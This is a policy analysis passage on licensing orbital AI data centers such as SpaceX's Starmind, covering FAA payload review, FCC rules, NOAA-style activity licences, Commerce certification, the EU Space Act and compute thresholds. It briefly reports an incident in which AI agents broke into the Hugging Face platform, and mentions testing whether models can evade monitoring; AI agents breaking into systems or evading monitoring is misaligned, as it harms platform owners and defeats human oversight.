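An honest answer about an AI1's function would have to mention AI computing. But the same regulation stops the FAA from judging the safety and security of "those aspects of payloads" that the FCC or the Commerce Department regulates. The older version exempted a whole payload if the FCC or NOAA regulated it. The word "aspects" narrowed the exemption, so the FAA now leaves a satellite's radio to the FCC but can still consider the rest, apparently including its computers. A company might reply that the GPUs are already regulated by BIS, which, like NOAA, belongs to the Commerce Department. The regulation's wording allows that argument because it names the "Department of Commerce", though the drafters almost certainly meant NOAA's control of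 imaging.

The statute gives the FAA weaker support than the regulation does. Under 51 USC 50904(c), the agency checks that a payload has all its required permits, and it may block the payload on security or foreign policy grounds "if no license, authorization, or permit is required". Starmind requires one from the FCC, so on a plain reading the FAA cannot use this separate power to stop it. The FAA could answer that Congress meant to fill gaps between agencies, and that computing is such a gap. It could also rely on its duty to license only launches that are consistent with national security. If the Pentagon objected to a particular satellite, the FAA could probably block its launch. A routine review of every satellite's chips would be much easier to challenge after *Loper Bright*.

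A satellite without any radio would face a stronger review. The FCC's rules define radio waves as frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz, and communication lasers operate far above that. An operator that relied entirely on lasers might need no FCC license, and then the FAA's power to block the payload would clearly apply. Few operators would risk flying without a radio, because it is the usual way to regain control of a satellite pointing in the wrong direction.

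The FAA has used payload review for a new kind of mission before. In 2016 it approved a lunar lander from Moon Express, an American start-up, although no agency licensed activities on the Moon. The company volunteered information and commitments beyond what the rules required so that the government could meet its treaty duties. An orbital data center operator could also do this voluntarily.

Even read generously, the FAA's powers end at launch. The agency has no general authority over what a satellite does in orbit, so it could not monitor a later change of customers or AI model. It can also approve a class of payloads at once, which makes sense for batches of nearly identical satellites but would let one description cover thousands of computers.

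### What SpaceX asked for

SpaceX filed its application on 30 January 2026. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company proposed up to one million satellites at altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km, some in sun-synchronous orbits and some in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. SpaceX described the system as a first step towards a civilization that can use the Sun's full power.

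Radio plays a small part in Starmind's design, because lasers and Starlink would carry most of the traffic. A customer's data might therefore never pass through the radios that SpaceX asked the FCC to license. SpaceX requested two bands for those radios, 18.3–19.3 gigahertz down and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz up, on a "non-interference, unprotected basis", which means that it must not interfere with other users and has no protection if they interfere with it.

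The company also sought exemptions from four sets of rules:

- processing rounds, in which the FCC considers competing constellations together and settles how they share spectrum
- milestones, the deadlines for launching satellites
- the surety bond, money that an operator forfeits if it doesn't launch
- part of a standard form that describes radio beams and orbits in detail

Milestones and bonds exist to stop companies from reserving spectrum they never use. SpaceX claimed no protection from interference, so it could reasonably argue that it was not keeping anyone else out. That argument is weaker for orbits, because a company that plans to fill the best dawn-dusk altitudes may discourage others from using them even if it shares its frequencies.

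In its two-page notice, the FCC invited comment on the application and the exemptions, without any question about chips, customers or uses of AI.

### The objections

Amazon's satellite subsidiary Kuiper Systems, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society each petitioned the FCC to deny the application. Smith reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the Secure World Foundation filed comments asking for a "robust technical review" of the extra launches, the effect on the atmosphere of so many satellites burning up, and the combined impact on optical and radio astronomy. The astronomers argued that the FCC should consider the effects on their telescopes because no other licensing agency could.

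SpaceX answered the petitions and comments in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed on 16 March. The FCC denied all three petitions.

The prominent objections in these disputes concerned collisions, spectrum and the sky, not who might rent a million AI computers, although the foundation did mention novel "governance considerations". The astronomers' argument would apply equally to the question of who rents the computers, because no other American agency licenses computing in orbit either.

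### What the FCC granted

The FCC's Space Bureau, the staff office that licenses satellites, released its order on 25 November 2026 as DA 26-1273. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) quotes its description of the decision as granted in part and deferred in part. The fullest short account comes from Canales (2026), in *Starmind: licensed, not proven*, a briefing for the satellite trade. (Canales used to work at Viasat, one of the losing petitioners.)

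| Subject | SpaceX's request | The FCC's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Number of satellites | Up to 1,000,000 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Altitude | 500 to 2,000 km | Six shells between 500 and 1,002 km |
| Debris plan | Approval | Accepted only below 600 km |
| Leaving dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun | Permission | Deferred |
| Deadlines | Exemption | First satellite by November 2033, all by November 2040 |
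| Bond | Exemption | None required |

The 600 km limit matters more than the total of one million satellites. Canales notes that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all of them above that limit, so most still lack an approved debris plan. The FCC requires satellites in low orbit that will burn up in the atmosphere to do so within five years of the end of their mission. Near 500 km, the thin air drags a dead satellite down within a few years. At 1,000 km it may stay up for centuries, so disposal depends on a working engine. This is presumably why the FCC treated the altitudes differently.

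The first deadline is loose and the later ones are impossible to meet. SpaceX has seven years to launch one satellite, but must then launch 10 percent of its planned million by November 2035, half by 2038 and all of them by 2040. The last stage alone would require 500,000 satellites in two years, or nearly 700 a day, while the whole world launched about 12 a day in 2025. By Canales' count, regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, so each would have to carry some 1,700 of these very large satellites. An operator that misses such deadlines usually loses permission for the satellites it hasn't launched, so SpaceX would lose very little if it applied for a million and launched only a few thousand.

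The order also contains ordinary radio conditions. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* mentions spectrum restrictions and safeguards against interference.

### What the FCC declined to examine

The FCC declined to carry out an environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) generally requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions, but in the autumn the FCC voted to exempt satellite licensing, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). The FCC had argued in earlier cases that the FAA considers the effects of launches and that the FCC's own debris rules deal with what happens to satellites afterwards. This leaves out how burning up a million satellites would affect the upper atmosphere, which was one of the Secure World Foundation's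 concerns.

In another licensing decision in July 2026, the Space Bureau confirmed that the debris rules did not consider the combined collision or casualty risk of a constellation. For each satellite, the rules required the risk of falling debris injuring or killing someone to be below 1 in 10,000. If a million satellites only just met that standard, the expected number of casualties would be about 100 per complete generation of the fleet. SpaceX's satellites may well burn up far more completely than the standard requires.

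The FCC also did not consider commercial viability. More than twenty years ago, it stopped asking applicants to show that they could afford to build and launch their satellites. Leaving that judgment to investors is sensible, but it means AI policymakers can learn almost nothing from a license about how much compute a company will have in orbit.

The accounts by Smith and Canales describe no condition on the type or number of chips, on customers or on uses of AI, and no separate national security review. Both accounts are short and the order is long, so it may contain a condition or review that they omit. A condition on computing would, however, contradict what the Space Bureau had decided about its own powers four months earlier. The FCC also commonly coordinates licences with other federal agencies, including the military, but mainly to protect the government's own radio systems.

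In making the case for approval, the FCC presented AI as a benefit of the system but, as far as these accounts show, did not examine how anyone would use it. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said that Starmind and its competitors would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

### Part 100: approval by default

The FCC decided the application under a new set of satellite rules, Part 100, which it adopted on 22 July 2026 to replace the older Part 25. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) calls the new process a "licensing assembly line" with a "default to yes". If an applicant certifies that its system meets the rules, the FCC presumes that approving it is in the public interest. Staff then concentrate on applications that fall into one of seven categories:

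- failure to make a required certification
- a request for a waiver
- access to the US market
- foreign ownership
- participation in a processing round
- constraints on spectrum
- coordination with federal agencies

None of these criteria concerns the satellite's purpose. A weather satellite and a satellite carrying 72 of Nvidia's best GPUs get the same treatment if their radios and debris plans are alike. When examining foreign ownership, the FCC would notice if a Chinese company owned the operator, but not if a Chinese company rented all the operator's computers.

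The process is also faster. The FCC has 30 days to publish an application or ask for missing information. The public then typically has 15 days to find the application and comment, including on computing, compared with 30 days for Starmind. If staff have not acted within 60 days after comments close, they must tell the applicant why.

Part 100 requires operators that join a processing round to post a $10 million bond, which falls to zero by the time they have deployed 90 percent of the system. Other operators post no bond but must operate compatibly with existing and future systems. Operators of orbital data centers that use lasers for most of their traffic can easily choose to do this, so the new rules make very large applications cheap.

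The default licence term rises from 15 years to 20. If the computers last about five years, an operator could fly four generations of chips under one licence. SpaceX has already told the FCC that it would design several versions of its hardware. An operator would need to tell the FCC about a new radio, but the FCC's rules give it no obvious reason to ask about a new GPU.

Hosted payloads also become simpler. The FCC wants to support "spacecraft-as-a-service", and Part 100 explicitly allows a hosted space station. The FCC uses "space station" to mean transmitters and receivers, so a rack of GPUs that uses the host's radio is probably not a station, in which case its owner needs no license. The export rules also appear not to cover the sale of such a rack in orbit, so a foreign buyer could acquire it without applying to the FCC or the export control agency.

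Under the new rules, the FCC can grant a license on condition that another review finishes before deployment or operation begins. The FCC also adopted a general framework for letting other expert agencies handle part of an application. It designed these tools mainly for radio coordination and debris, but if Congress gave an agency the job of reviewing orbital computers, the FCC could already make a license conditional on that review being completed.

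### Whether the FCC could regulate computing

The FCC's clearest statement of the limits of its licensing authority came in a case about a mirror in orbit. Reflect Orbital, an American start-up that wants to sell sunlight at night by reflecting it from orbit, asked to fly one test satellite, Earendil-1. More than 1,800 individuals wrote to the FCC, and most of the record concerned the mirror. Astronomers and others warned about bright skies, glare and eye damage. In the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026), released on 9 July, the Space Bureau approved the satellite and held that it could not regulate the mirror. It wrote that its licensing authority "does not inherently extend to all activities that a spacecraft conducts in ...".

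The bureau reasoned from the statute, which gives the FCC power over radio transmissions and the equipment and services "incidental" to them. It reviewed the radio that steers the mirror and the debris that the satellite might create, but treated the reflected light as a separate activity. A computing satellite fits the same pattern. It uses radio to let the operator control it, and perhaps to let customers reach it, but the computing on its chips is not radio, and if anything the radio is incidental to the computing.

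The FCC may also approve only licenses that serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". The bureau replied that courts do not let it use this phrase to reach beyond the rest of the Act. It cited *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), in which a federal appeals court struck down a rule about anti-copying technology in digital televisions. The court held that the FCC's power over receiving a signal does not extend to the internal design of consumer electronics. This is the most difficult precedent for anyone who wants the FCC to regulate AI chips, because a GPU also operates after the signal has arrived. The bureau also cited *Loper Bright*, and said that new obligations for a whole industry should come from a public rulemaking rather than from conditions on one license.

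The FCC relies on a phrase about the effective use of radio to regulate how satellites burn up. Those who favor a broader reading can cite this as evidence that its powers already extend well beyond radio equipment. But debris affects the use of radio because it can destroy other companies' transmitters. It would be hard to find such a link for AI workloads, since a satellite running a chatbot does not normally interfere with anyone's radio.

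National security offers a better argument. The Communications Act lists national defense among the reasons for creating the FCC. In 2021 the agency revoked China Telecom's permission to provide telephone and data services in the United States, on the ground that the Chinese government could exploit the company, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision the following year. The FCC acted under a different section of the Act from the one that covers satellite licenses, but both use a public-interest standard. The case suggests that the FCC could refuse a satellite license because of who would control the satellite, but not that it could tell an American operator which models to run or which customers to refuse.

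The bureau's approach is also somewhat lopsided. It counted the promotion of American innovation, including the mirror technology, as a reason to approve Earendil-1, but held that the mirror's possible harms were outside its authority. Carr's remark about Starmind has the same imbalance. The bureau's defense is that the Act tells it to encourage new technologies and puts the burden of proof on their opponents. That explains why the benefits count, but a reader could fairly conclude that if an agency cannot weigh an activity's harms, it should not rely much on the activity's benefits.

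The narrow reading is probably right about computing itself, and a court would probably agree. But the question is not fully settled, because the Space Bureau, rather than the full Commission, made the decision and limited its finding to "this instance". The bureau also concluded, as an alternative ground, that a single short test was unlikely to do the harm objectors feared, and that reasoning would not apply to a million satellites.

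The mirror case also shows how a license can include promises that the FCC says it could not demand. Reflect Orbital had told the agency that it would coordinate with NASA and the National Science Foundation to protect astronomy. The license requires the company to operate in line with its commitments, so that promise became a condition. If an orbital data center operator wrote in its application that it would verify large customers, the FCC could likewise make that commitment a license condition, though it could not require the operator to offer it. A company might volunteer the commitment to win government customers or to avoid a fight over approval.

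### Four other countries

Several countries license the operation of the satellite itself, which gives their regulators an easier route to questions about computing.

In the United Kingdom, the Civil Aviation Authority licenses satellite operators under the Space Industry Act 2018 or the Outer Space Act 1986, depending mainly on where they operate from. Ofcom, the communications regulator, handles radio separately. The 1986 act forbids licensing an activity that would endanger the public, breach the country's international obligations or impair its national security, and it allows conditions that let officials inspect and test the operator's equipment. These provisions don't mention AI chips, but a British regulator that thought an orbital data center threatened national security could ask about the computers on board without first having to argue that they were part of a radio.

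Japan examines use more directly. Under its Space Activities Act of 2016, an operator that controls a satellite from a facility in Japan needs a license from the prime minister, and the application must state the purpose and method of the satellite's use. The government checks that these are compatible with Japan's basic space law, its treaty obligations and public safety. The operator needs permission to change the stated use. A company licensed to run weather models might therefore need new permission before using the same GPUs to find warships, although "data processing" in the original application might be vague enough to cover both.

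Luxembourg's space law of 2020 requires operators to get authorization from a minister, who considers the planned activity, its risks and the operator's technical and financial means. The law also provides for supervision after launch. These provisions give Luxembourg a basis in law for asking operators about computing, but a small country that wants to attract space companies may hesitate to ask more than competing countries do.

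China controls civilian launches through interim measures from 2002, which the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense now administers. An applicant must show that its project will not endanger national security, damage the national interest or violate China's foreign policy or treaties. The measures also cover satellites launched abroad that a Chinese company will acquire in orbit, so a Chinese firm that arranged before launch to take over a foreign computing satellite would need Beijing's permission. The approval criteria are broad enough for officials to ask about chips and workloads, but they protect China's interests. A foreign government therefore could not assume that a Chinese licence meant anyone had checked for the uses that worry it.

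## Options for a licence that covers the computing

A government can license a piece of equipment, an event or an activity. The FCC licenses a satellite's transmitter, and the FAA licenses its launch, an event that is over within hours. An activity licence covers what the operator does with the satellite for as long as the satellite works. Only this kind of licence could keep covering an orbital data center as its customers change, and it also comes closest to the "continuing supervision" that the Outer Space Treaty requires.

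The United States already licenses one activity in orbit this way, which is taking pictures of the Earth.

### How the United States licenses cameras in orbit

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 requires private companies to have a licence from the Commerce Department to run an Earth-imaging system. The Office of Space Commerce, part of NOAA, issues the licences. A licensee must operate in a way that protects national security and respects US international obligations, report the satellite's orbit and how it collects data, and notify the government of significant agreements with foreign parties. The Secretary of Defense determines what national security requires, and the Secretary of State does the same for international obligations.

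Under rules adopted in 2020, the conditions depend on whether someone else already sells similar images.

| Tier | Who else can supply similar images | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources outside the US licensing system, such as foreign companies | The minimum that the act requires |
| 2 | Only other American licensees | Also limited-operations directives |
| 3 | Nobody | Also temporary conditions, for three years at most |

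A limited-operations directive is an order to temporarily restrict the collection or sale of images, for example images of a war zone. The government can also inspect the ground facilities where a licensee plans and stores its images.

The 2006 rules were stricter. Restrictions could last as long as the licence, and reviews often overran their 120-day limit. The rules also covered nearly any camera. In March 2018 SpaceX cut off its live video of a launch because NOAA had decided the camera on the rocket's upper stage needed a licence. The first draft of the new rules, in 2019, sorted systems by risk. Companies objected that it would leave their best satellites under open-ended restrictions while foreign rivals sold similar pictures. NOAA switched to the availability test and exempted cameras that mainly monitor their own spacecraft.

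That test loosens the rules automatically as foreign competitors improve. A separate law prohibits American companies' satellite pictures of Israel from being sharper than those on sale elsewhere. In 2020 the limit went from 2 metres to 40 centimetres, allowing sharper pictures.

The power to restrict imaging also gives the government leverage. In 2001 it bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's pictures of Afghanistan instead of ordering the owner to stop taking them, and during the recent conflict with Iran informal pressure was enough to restrict imaging.

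### What carries over to computing

Much of this would work for an orbital data center. The duty to report foreign agreements could apply to a foreign firm's five-year lease of all 72 GPUs on a satellite, which no register or export rule now covers. If the Defense Department made the security judgments, a space office would not have to assess AI models. Automatic expiry would suit a technology that changes every year. Inspectors on the ground could examine customer accounts, encryption keys and the log of commands sent to each satellite.

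The tiers would not work because anyone can rent the same GPUs from a data center in Virginia, so the availability test would put almost every orbital data center in Tier 1, which has the fewest conditions. A computing licence would need tiers based on capacity.

Compliance is also much harder to check for computing than for imaging. A picture shows the place, the level of detail and often the time of day, so if an operator sells a forbidden image, the buyer, a journalist or a rival may notice. A workload may leave nothing behind once the next customer's program has overwritten the chip's memory, and if the customer encrypted its data, even the operator may never have known what the workload was. The regulator would therefore depend on records made when the workload ran.

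A camera's resolution is more or less fixed at launch, but a new model can switch a chip from finding lifeboats to finding warships within hours. An imaging order can specify an area and a date. An equivalent order for computing would have to specify either a type of program or a customer. Specifying a customer is more practical, because the operator might be unable to recognize the type of program.

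Loring (2026), a partner at the American law firm Jones Walker, draws the opposite lesson about timing in *When Satellites Think for Themselves*. Loring argues that operators can't easily update or override AI systems in orbit, so governments must set limits before launch. This may be true of the software that steers a satellite around debris, but an orbital data center runs whatever its customers upload. A review before launch can settle which chips are aboard, but its information about the models will soon be out of date.

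### The routes compared

Four routes are open to the United States. The European Union is writing a law of its own, which would also affect American companies.

| Route | Who would decide | Legal change needed | What it would cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in FAA payload review | FAA, after consulting Defense and State | New FAA rule, probably backed by Congress | Every payload launched from American soil or by an American company | Changes after launch; American satellites on foreign companies' rockets abroad |
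| Conditions in the FCC licence | FCC | Act of Congress, except for promises an applicant volunteers | Satellites with an American radio licence | Hosted racks of GPUs; satellites that use only lasers |
| Authorization for novel activities | Commerce Department, with other agencies | None if voluntary; act of Congress if compulsory | The whole mission, including changes in orbit | Anyone who doesn't apply, while it is voluntary |
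| Rules on the AI developer | State or federal AI regulators | Act of Congress for a national rule | Large models, wherever the chips are | Satellite operators and customers that build no large model |
| EU Space Act | EU and national authorities | Adoption by Parliament and Council | Operators that serve EU customers, wherever they are based | What the computers run; satellites launched before 2030 |

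The FAA would need to change the least. It already asks what a payload is for and could also ask for the number and type of chips, which its regulation does not require as of December 2026. Its review suits facts that cannot change after launch, but not promises about future customers.

The FCC has much more leverage over operators, since they need an FCC radio licence for as long as the satellite flies. But the Space Bureau's July 2026 ruling on the orbital mirror suggests that computing is outside the FCC's authority, and the accounts of the Starmind order mention no condition on computing. The FCC would be more useful as an enforcer for another agency that examined the computers.

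### Mission authorization

Mission authorization means permission for everything a company does in space, including the parts that no agency now regulates. Politicians have argued for years over who should grant it. Payload's *Commerce unveils one stop licensing proposal for novel space missions* recounts that in 2023 the Biden administration proposed dividing the job. The FAA would have overseen transport in space and the safety of people on space stations, and the Commerce Department would have overseen uncrewed operations. Congress had a plan that gave everything to Commerce, but both plans stalled.

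In August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14335, which told Commerce to propose a process for activities that the Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorize but that existing rules do not clearly govern. The Office of Space Commerce responded in March with the *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026). The proposal would create a voluntary Space Commerce Certification, and it lists orbital data centers among the activities that may need commitments of their own.

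An applicant would describe its satellites' physical form, launch and planned operations, and attest that the satellites are not weapons. One application could cover many satellites if the applicant could anticipate what they would do. Other agencies would normally have 30 days to comment, and Commerce would have to decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed. Commerce would have to approve the mission unless the applicant was unlikely to keep its commitments or the mission threatened national security, foreign relations, international obligations or safety.

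An agency that wanted to impose a condition would have to explain in writing that:

- the risk is specific and compelling
- the condition would be effective against it
- the government cannot currently reduce the risk without the condition
- no less restrictive measure would do

This test is strict, but some licence conditions on computing might pass it. The Defense Department could probably justify requiring operators to declare their chips, since this would burden them little and no existing licence requires it. It could also make a decent case for requiring customer records, since the export rules do not require a company that launches from Texas to investigate its customers. A ban on particular workloads would probably fail, because an agency could hardly call it effective if nobody could check compliance.

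A certified company would also have to report material changes, including changes in its "operational concept" and in ownership or control. Leasing out every GPU on a satellite might count as a material change, but the proposal does not mention customers or leases. The government would normally supervise companies through periodic attestations and limited reporting, and would review them more closely if it saw credible signs of a violation.

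The certification's main weakness is that companies aren't required to have it. In August the Office of Space Commerce's *Call For Interest* (2026) invited companies to join a pilot and stated that a certification granted during it would have "no direct legal effect" on its own. Participants still need their FCC and FAA licences. The office chose four participants in November and then published a draft application form for comment, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page.

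The proposal also excludes communications and imaging satellites, on the grounds that existing rules clearly cover them. This might make a satellite ineligible if it takes pictures and processes them on board, as most computing satellites now in orbit do.

Companies may still want the certification. The March proposal suggests that the FAA could accept it in place of parts of payload review, and that the FCC could waive its debris rules for operators that hold the certification and comply with it. SpaceX might find the waiver attractive, because the FCC has not accepted the company's debris plan for satellites above 600 km.

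Critics disagree about whether the proposal does too much or too little. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) says it may help companies deal with the government but isn't a complete solution. Swope (2026) warns in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?* that it may increase the uncertainty it is supposed to reduce. Mondaq's legal commentary *Cleared for launch* argues that Commerce appears to be bypassing the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public before making binding rules.

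That objection is weak while certification is optional. It would become serious if the FCC and FAA made certification the only practical way to get a licence, because the scheme would then be effectively compulsory. A lasting version therefore needs an act of Congress. The Disruptive Competition Project wants such an act to put one agency in charge of novel activities, apply the rules for equivalent activities on the ground, and let regulators make exceptions where those rules are impractical in space.

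### Rules on the developer

A law can also regulate the company that builds an AI model, wherever the chips are. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, which explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards, which report a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic proposes also requiring regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation in late November.

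Regulating developers is the best route for dangers that come from the model itself. A developer could not escape the rules by training in orbit, and regulators would not need to know which satellite did the work. But the rules do not apply to a company that only rents out GPUs, and they would be hard to enforce against a developer in Shenzhen. A model that finds warships may also be far too small to be covered. Developer rules would therefore complement a computing licence. SpaceX, which develops both frontier models and satellites, could be subject to both.

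### The EU Space Act

The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025 to replace differing national laws with common rules. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the proposed rules cover authorization, registration, supervision, orbital safety, cybersecurity and environmental impact, and some would apply to foreign operators that provide space services or space-based data to EU customers. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, would give foreign operators three ways to enter the market. None would automatically recognize the permission American companies already hold at home.

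The cybersecurity rules would matter most for an orbital data center. They would help protect customers' data and the link that controls the satellite. The act does not regulate which models a customer runs, and no part of it is designed for AI chips. It would help AI policy mainly by giving European regulators a formal relationship with foreign operators, which the EU could later use to ask about computing.

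The EU Space Act will take years to come into effect. In May the member states still disagreed about its scope, its exemptions for dual-use activities and the division of authority, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). Nacimiento wrote in *EU Space Act* (2026) in July that Parliament had yet to adopt its first position, and the legislative tracker BILL still listed the proposal at first reading on 12 November. According to the tracker, the act would apply 24 months after entering into force and would exclude anything launched before 1 January 2030. Starcloud's 2027 satellites would therefore be exempt, as would those launched in the first years of Starmind.

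### What a computing licence might require

A licence for the computing could be fairly short. It would not need to list permitted programs, because regulators could not check compliance with the list and operators would have to amend it constantly.

| Term | What the operator would do |
|---|---|
| Chips and power | Before launch, declare the type, number and serial numbers of the AI chips and the maximum power for computing |
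| Customer records | Verify the name, headquarters and ultimate parent of anyone who can load programs onto a large number of chips, and keep records of who used which chips and when |
| Security | Protect the command link, encryption keys, ground stations and stored models |
| Changes | Report a new owner, a long lease, or a new party with the power to load software |
| Incidents | Report break-ins, loss of control and serious misuse |
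| Shutdown | Keep a tested means of stopping the computing while the spacecraft stays under control |

Inspectors can compare the declaration with the hardware before launch. The customer records partly make up for the difficulty of checking a workload afterwards. If investigators later learn that a model came from a certain company, they can look up when that company had access and to how many chips.

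Loring suggests a reporting system for incidents in orbit, modelled on the one in aviation, where regulators put learning ahead of blame so that companies have less reason to hide mistakes. Reporting deadlines would allow for the times when a satellite is out of contact. Loring also warns against promises that wouldn't work in practice, such as a contractual right to audit hardware that nobody can visit, and instead recommends remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report of the software it has loaded. A licence could require chips that support this, since an operator can't add the feature after launch.

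A shutdown mechanism has to stop the GPUs without cutting power to the radio and engine, or it would turn a working satellite into debris. The most difficult choice is whether the US government should hold its own shutdown key. If it did, it could act against an operator that refused an order, but anyone who stole the key could disable the whole constellation. Foreign customers would also hesitate to depend on a computer that the US government could switch off directly. Leaving the key with the operator, under a legal duty to obey a shutdown order, is safer for ordinary licensees but would fail against an operator willing to break the law.

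Some of this information is commercially sensitive. The March proposal lets applicants mark paragraphs that contain trade secrets or export-controlled details, and a computing licence could do the same.

### Where to set the threshold

Almost every satellite has a computer, so requiring a licence for all computing in orbit would repeat the mistake NOAA made with the camera on SpaceX's rocket. The simplest limit would be a maximum amount of computing per satellite, but operators could easily avoid it.

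Suppose the law required a licence for any satellite with a TPP above 12 million, the figure BIS uses for data centers in its November rule. (TPP is the export rules' measure of chip performance.) An operator could put 50 Rubin GPUs on each satellite instead of 72. At the lower end of Nvidia's performance figures, each satellite would have a TPP of 7 million and need no licence. A thousand of them would have a combined TPP of 7 billion, equivalent to about 440,000 H100s.

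Adding up all the chips an operator owns would require licences for some fleets whose chips can't be used together. A company with a thousand small satellites, each using one H100 to look for wildfires in its own pictures, would reach a total processing performance of almost 16 million and need a licence. A better rule would add up all the chips that one customer could use for a single job, including chips on different satellites if lasers connect them. Satellites belonging to different companies should count together when the companies sell their capacity as one service.

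If the limit is in TPP, more satellites will exceed it every year as chips improve, including some with modest purposes. A limit in kilowatts avoids this, but satellites just under it will do more computing with each new generation of chips. A regulator could use TPP and review the figure about every two years.

AI laws often use a different threshold, the number of operations used to train one model. The usual figure is 10²⁶. But on 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). A licence that depended on 10²⁶ operations would therefore not cover the training of some of the world's most capable models.

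Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion about AI law in general. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that relying only on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June.

A lower threshold would cover a single satellite. The 72 GPUs on an AI1 satellite would need about 460 days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only 46 days to perform 10²⁵. Real training runs are slower, partly because chips wait for data and developers often use more precise arithmetic than the 4-bit arithmetic used for these estimates. Even at a third of full speed, one satellite would reach 10²⁵ operations in under five months.

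David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden small developers while large ones could easily absorb the cost. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about a hundred times that much computing. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison, since some leading models evidently use much less than he supposed. His point about costs still stands, and it applies to satellites too, because a fixed legal bill that SpaceX would barely notice could burden a start-up with two spacecraft.

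Any threshold for training, however low, also misses inference, which is likely to be Starmind's main business.

Some AI companies want to measure models more directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers refine it. This measure misses what a model gains from later reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with other evidence, such as how well they can evade monitoring. A satellite operator can't run such tests on a customer's encrypted model, so they belong in rules for developers. A space licence should use the capacity of the hardware, which the operator knows.

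### The case against a special licence

Many arguments against a computing licence start from the fact that there is very little to license yet. Nobody has shown that large orbital data centers can be profitable, and rules written in 2027 might suit designs that nobody builds. Tokos cites the same doubts to argue for more oversight, and wants the American agencies that deal with space communications to form a joint task force. She is mostly concerned about investors and competition, which a computing licence would not address.

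The lack of experience is a good reason to leave out detailed rules on operations, which a regulator can add later. It is a weaker reason to delay hardware requirements, because if the first satellites launch without chips that can identify themselves or a separate way to stop the computing, their owners can't add these features in orbit. Commerce's plan to learn from a few real applications could help if at least one is for an orbital data center.

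A strict licence might also drive companies abroad. The risk is real, since foreign competition was the main reason NOAA loosened its rules for satellite imaging. An operator could incorporate in a country with lighter requirements, and the Disruptive Competition Project warns of flags of convenience like those in shipping.

For the next few years, however, a company that moved abroad would probably still depend on SpaceX for cheap launches and on Nvidia for chips. The United States could make a computing declaration part of payload review, which also applies to foreign satellites launched from American soil. This leverage will shrink as other countries develop cheap rockets, and it has never applied to China's own constellations. It is strong enough to support modest requirements but probably not an expensive licence, because rivals could advertise that they don't require one.

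The most persuasive objection is that data centers on the ground need no equivalent licence. A data center in Virginia can take on a large Chinese customer without an export licence, and running a model 600 km up does not make it more dangerous. If the government is worried about what AI can do, a rule that applies only in orbit would miss nearly all the world's AI chips and penalize the few companies that put theirs in space.

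But some differences justify separate treatment. The Outer Space Treaty makes the United States responsible for what its companies do in orbit and obliges it to supervise them. The treaty imposes no such duty for a warehouse in Virginia, where officials with a warrant can enter, count the chips and have the power cut off. A space licence should require a declaration of chips, reports of changes and a means of shutdown, to substitute for the powers that the government already has on the ground. Congress should instead require customer checks of every large provider, whether in orbit or on the ground, because a visit to the warehouse would not reveal who is renting its GPUs either.

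## Verifying the hardware: what can be counted before and after launch

A declaration of chips is of little use unless somebody can check it. Anyone with a good telescope can measure a satellite's size and roughly estimate how much computing it can do. It is nearly impossible to tell from outside which chips it carries, so an inspector has to look before launch. Radars track every large satellite, but they can't confirm that the chips its owner claims to have put in it are aboard. Those chips may still be on the ground, for example in Shenzhen.

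### Estimating capacity from the solar panels

A satellite's chips cannot use more electricity, on average, than its solar panels generate. Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces it, so:

power ≤ cell efficiency × 1,361 W/m² × panel area

Suppose a satellite has 300 square metres of solar panels that convert 30% of sunlight into electricity, which is close to the best that spacecraft solar cells achieve. Sunlight in Earth orbit provides about 1,361 watts per square metre, so the panels produce at most 0.30 × 1,361 × 300 watts, or about 122 kilowatts. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, and its share of the memory, networking, ordinary processors and pumps might bring that to 1.5 kilowatts. The satellite can therefore run about 80 such chips.

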